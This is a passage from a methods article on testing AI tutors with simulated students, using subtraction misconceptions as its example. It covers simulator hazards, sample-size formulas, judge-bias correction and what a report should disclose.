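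| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the prompted user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Two assistants were trained, one with the prompted user and one with the fine-tuned user. They look equally good when tested with the prompted user, but differ by about 10 points when tested with the other simulators. In a study of writing tasks, 283 people compared the assistants' replies in pairs. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the prompted user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is close to chance.

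Tests with the unfamiliar simulators thus identified the better assistant but still overrated the other, which scored 12 points above the untrained assistant even though people noticed no improvement. The judges may explain some of this overrating, because the two models that supplied the training reward also produced these scores. Changing the judge helps only if the new one has different weaknesses, and Adak and colleagues warn that a separate checking model can share the biases of the simulator or the reward.

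A simulator that wasn't used in training can still have the same faults as the one that was. Five of the seven models in the feedback experiment corrected themselves after almost any feedback, so a tutor that had learned from one of them to say only "try again" would do almost as well with the other four. Testing the tutor on AdaTutor's simulated students would reveal the problem, because they ignore requests to retry. But they also gain little from brief hints or questions, so a tutor whose questions help real children could fail the same test.

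## How should a test with simulated students be designed and reported?

If a school wants to check a developer's claim that assistant A corrects subtraction misconceptions more reliably than assistant B, simulated pupils can provide some of the evidence. The tester has to decide in advance what counts as a correction and check the simulated pupils before relying on them.

### From a claim to a measurement

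The developer's claim doesn't specify which misconceptions it covers, which pupils have them, or how to tell whether a pupil has recovered. A testable version might cover simulated eight-year-olds who each have one of 50 known subtraction bugs. After talking to an assistant, each pupil solves, without its help, three new problems that the pupil's bug would get wrong. An ordinary program marks the answers. The assistant has failed with that pupil if two or more answers are wrong, whether the errors come from the old bug or a new one. The claim is then that assistant A fails less often than assistant B.

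This test needs a responsive simulator because a correction may depend on what the pupil says when the assistant asks about the ones column. A scripted novice is still useful for a simpler side test that sends both assistants the same opening messages and counts how often each accepts a wrong answer.

The tester then writes down what each pupil knows and what would change the pupil's mind, aiming for level E3 of the epistemic state specification. As in the design described earlier, a program works out the answers, while language models interpret the assistant's replies and write the pupil's messages.

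### Good enough for which job?

A simulator can work well for one purpose and be useless for another. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated students to predict the difficulty of 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national assessment in the United States, which publishes the share of real pupils who answered each question correctly. Language models answered every question as a class of pupils at four skill levels. The share of simulated pupils who answered correctly correlated with the real share at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

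Qwen3 4B, one of the ten models tested, reached about 0.6 in each grade, which is useful for a first rough sorting of questions. In the feedback experiment, the same model corrected itself more than nine times out of ten whatever the teacher said, so it would be nearly useless for comparing A with B. The tutoring test measures how simulated students react to help, whereas ranking questions only requires them to fail more often on the harder ones.

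Adak and colleagues ask researchers to state what they validated, what they validated it against, and for which use. They call the property that matters most here *interventional fidelity*, which means that the simulated learner changes as a real one would after different tutor actions.

### Five hazards to check for

Adak and colleagues list five ways in which a simulated student can make a tutor look better than it is. The checks in this table apply their advice to the subtraction pupils:

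| Hazard | Effect on the comparison | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fake confusion | The pupil sounds lost but recovers after any reply, so a correct diagnosis earns nothing. | Before any tutoring, set 20 problems, some of them reworded, and compare each answer with the one the bug predicts. Then run the three-feedback check. |
| Competence or answer leakage | The pupil uses borrowing, or a model answer in its prompt, and succeeds with both assistants. | Search the simulator's prompts for correct answers. Let the pupil chat with a partner who never mentions subtraction, then test it again. The bug should still be there. |
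| Profile leakage | The pupil recites its profile ("I always take the smaller digit from the larger"), so neither assistant has to diagnose anything. | Change one part of the profile at a time. A new personality should change the wording but not the answers, and a new bug should change the answers. Count how often the first message states the rule. |
| Circularity between simulator and judge | Related models play the pupil and grade the assistant, and may share a taste for certain replies. | Repeat the whole comparison with a pupil and a judge from other model families, and have people grade a sample. |
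| Mismatched learning speed | The pupil masters borrowing after one hint, so an assistant that gives up early loses nothing. | Compare the pupil's errors on the first, second and later practice problems with records of children who had the same bug. |

The tester should set pass marks for the simulator before seeing any results for A and B. For example, a simulator might pass only if at least 90% of its answers before tutoring match the bug and no more than 5% of its pupils recover after chatting about something else. These limits are a matter of judgement, but choosing them afterwards would tempt the tester to keep whichever simulator favoured the preferred assistant. Learning speed is the hardest thing to check because it requires data from children. Without such data, the tester should label the speed a guess in the published report.

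It also helps to read what the pupils write when they don't recover. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* sorts replies to feedback into six kinds. A pupil who sticks to 63 might ask why it is wrong to take the smaller digit from the larger, or thank the teacher and ignore the feedback. Both replies count as keeping the misconception, but the first gives the assistant much more information for its next reply.

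### Running both assistants

The tester should save each simulated pupil and give one copy to assistant A and another to assistant B, with the same first problem and the same message limit. The tester should also record each assistant's exact version and instructions, since a later update could change the result.

Two extra runs can expose faults in the test itself. The first compares A with itself, so any difference must be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a null test. If repeated null tests find a "significant" difference much more than 5% of the time, the tester is underestimating how much results vary by chance. The second run uses an assistant that only writes "try again". If it does about as well as A, the simulated pupils don't respond differently to good and bad help.

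Setting the simulator's randomness to zero, as TeachArena did, makes the conversations easier to repeat, but it can distort the failure rate. A simulated pupil who would otherwise keep the bug in six of ten conversations might keep it in all ten. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a similar warning about the model under test and recommends averaging several answers at the normal setting.

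### How many conversations?

Suppose that B really fails with 14% of pupils, close to the failure rate that Kasneci and Kasneci found for two leading models under pressure, and A with 10%. By the standard formula, the number of conversations needed with each assistant is

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_B-p_A)^2}=7.84\times\frac{0.0900+0.1204}{0.04^2}\approx 1{,}030$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this calculation.

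In SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues paid $0.09 for a tutoring conversation with a simulated user who had a profile and $5.33 for one with a person. At those prices, the 2,060 conversations would cost about $190 with simulated pupils or $11,000 with people. But the people in SimulatorArena were adults on a crowdwork platform. A trial with eight-year-olds would also need schools, parental consent and supervision.

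The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. Suppose the tester creates ten simulated pupils with the Smaller-From-Larger bug, some shy and some confident. If A has a good way of explaining borrowing, it will probably succeed with most of the ten. Those successes are partly the same evidence counted repeatedly. If all ten always had the same outcome, they would provide only as much evidence as one conversation.

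Miller measured this effect on MGSM, a test with 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages. The standard error, which measures how much a score could vary by chance, was 1.88 times as large once the calculation treated the versions of each problem as related. The number of conversations needed grows with the square of that ratio, so a similar effect on the comparison between A and B would multiply it by about 3.5:

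| | Independent conversations | With an effect as large as in MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with each assistant | 1,030 | 3,640 |
| Total cost, simulated | $190 | $660 |
| Total cost, people | $11,000 | $39,000 |

EduFrameTrap's 2,268 test conversations per assistant also aren't independent, because they come from only 252 misconceptions. Kasneci and Kasneci kept all nine versions of a misconception together when they split the benchmark into one part for refining their method and another for testing. But they calculated their published margins of error of two to three points as if the conversations were independent, so the margins are probably somewhat too narrow.

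Giving both assistants the same pupils reduces the number of conversations needed. Some pupils will be hard for both assistants, and comparing the two results for each pupil cancels out this shared difficulty. If those results have a correlation of 0.3, the tester needs about 720 conversations instead of 1,030. A small pilot can estimate both effects before the tester decides how many conversations to run.

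With only 50 bugs, the tester soon learns a great deal about those 50, but adding conversations reveals little about any others. To make a claim about subtraction misconceptions in general, the tester needs more bugs and has to analyze each bug, with all its conversations, as one unit. If the claim is only about these 50 bugs, 1,030 conversations spread evenly among them are enough. But the average then gives a rare bug as much weight as a common one, so the tester should also report an average weighted by how often children have each bug.

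Looking at many results separately also raises the risk of finding a difference by chance. If A and B were equally good and the tester compared them on ten separate groups of bugs, the tester would have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The *evalci* library corrects for this across every comparison between models, including any the user might prefer not to report.

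### Auditing the judge

A program marks the pupils' final answers, but language models make other judgements in this test. One might count how often each assistant endorses a wrong rule. Another decides whether the pupil has a good reason to doubt the rule, and its mistakes directly affect the failure rates. Teachers should therefore label a sample of both models' decisions.

They need to do this separately for A and B. Suppose A endorses the wrong rule in 10% of conversations and B in 14%, but B does it more politely. The judge catches 80% of A's endorsements and only 50% of B's, and it wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations with either assistant. The share of endorsements it catches is its *sensitivity*, and the share of other conversations it correctly passes, here 98%, is its *specificity*. A standard correction estimates the true rate from the judge's raw rate:

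$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{raw rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

| Rate of endorsing the wrong rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Judge's raw rate | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Corrected with the average sensitivity, 65% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| Corrected with each assistant's own sensitivity | 10.0% | 14.0% |

The raw rates rank the assistants in the wrong order, and the shared correction widens the false gap. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Judges graded two models' answers to biology questions and were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. A shared correction confidently favoured the wrong model.

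The labelled sample has to be large enough to contain enough failures. If teachers label 200 random conversations with A, only about 20 will contain an endorsement, so an estimated sensitivity of 80% could be off by plus or minus 18 points or so. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends confidence intervals that include both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the test itself. Labelling can easily cost more than the simulation. At five minutes per conversation and $20 an hour, the rate that Dou and colleagues paid, labelling 400 conversations would cost about $670.

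### Repeating part of the test with children

Without real learners, the test can't show learning gains, the fourth level of the evidence ladder. A school may not be able to recruit 1,030 children for each assistant, but it can still test the simulator with a smaller group.

Suppose 100 children with known bugs use assistant A, another 100 use assistant B, and 40 of the first group still fail afterwards. The margin of error on that 40% failure rate is about 10 percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to reject a simulated failure rate of 10%. But with failure rates near 40%, the trial would reliably detect a difference between the assistants only if it were about 19 points or more. Children in the same class also share a teacher, which makes their results less independent.

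The tester can also compare the conversations, for example by counting how often children and simulated pupils explain their method without being asked. A second test a few weeks later would show whether the old bug comes back. The group of children should include some whose errors fit no known bug, because the simulation leaves such pupils out. If the tester adjusts the simulator to match this group, the next check needs a different group of children.

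### What to disclose

| Part of the test | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Claim | Intended use, kinds of pupil and misconception, definition of failure, and smallest difference that matters, with the date when the tester fixed them |
| Simulated student | Model and version, full prompts, randomness setting, and epistemic state specification |
| Validation | Results of all five checks, including failed ones, and the human data behind them |
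| Assistants | Versions, dates and instructions |
| Size | Number of conversations and number of separate misconceptions |
| Results | Both failure rates, the difference with its margin, and every comparison made |
| Judge | Model, rubric, number of human labels, and sensitivity and specificity for each assistant |
| Real learners | Who they were, how many took part, what they did without help, and how much later, or a statement that there were none |
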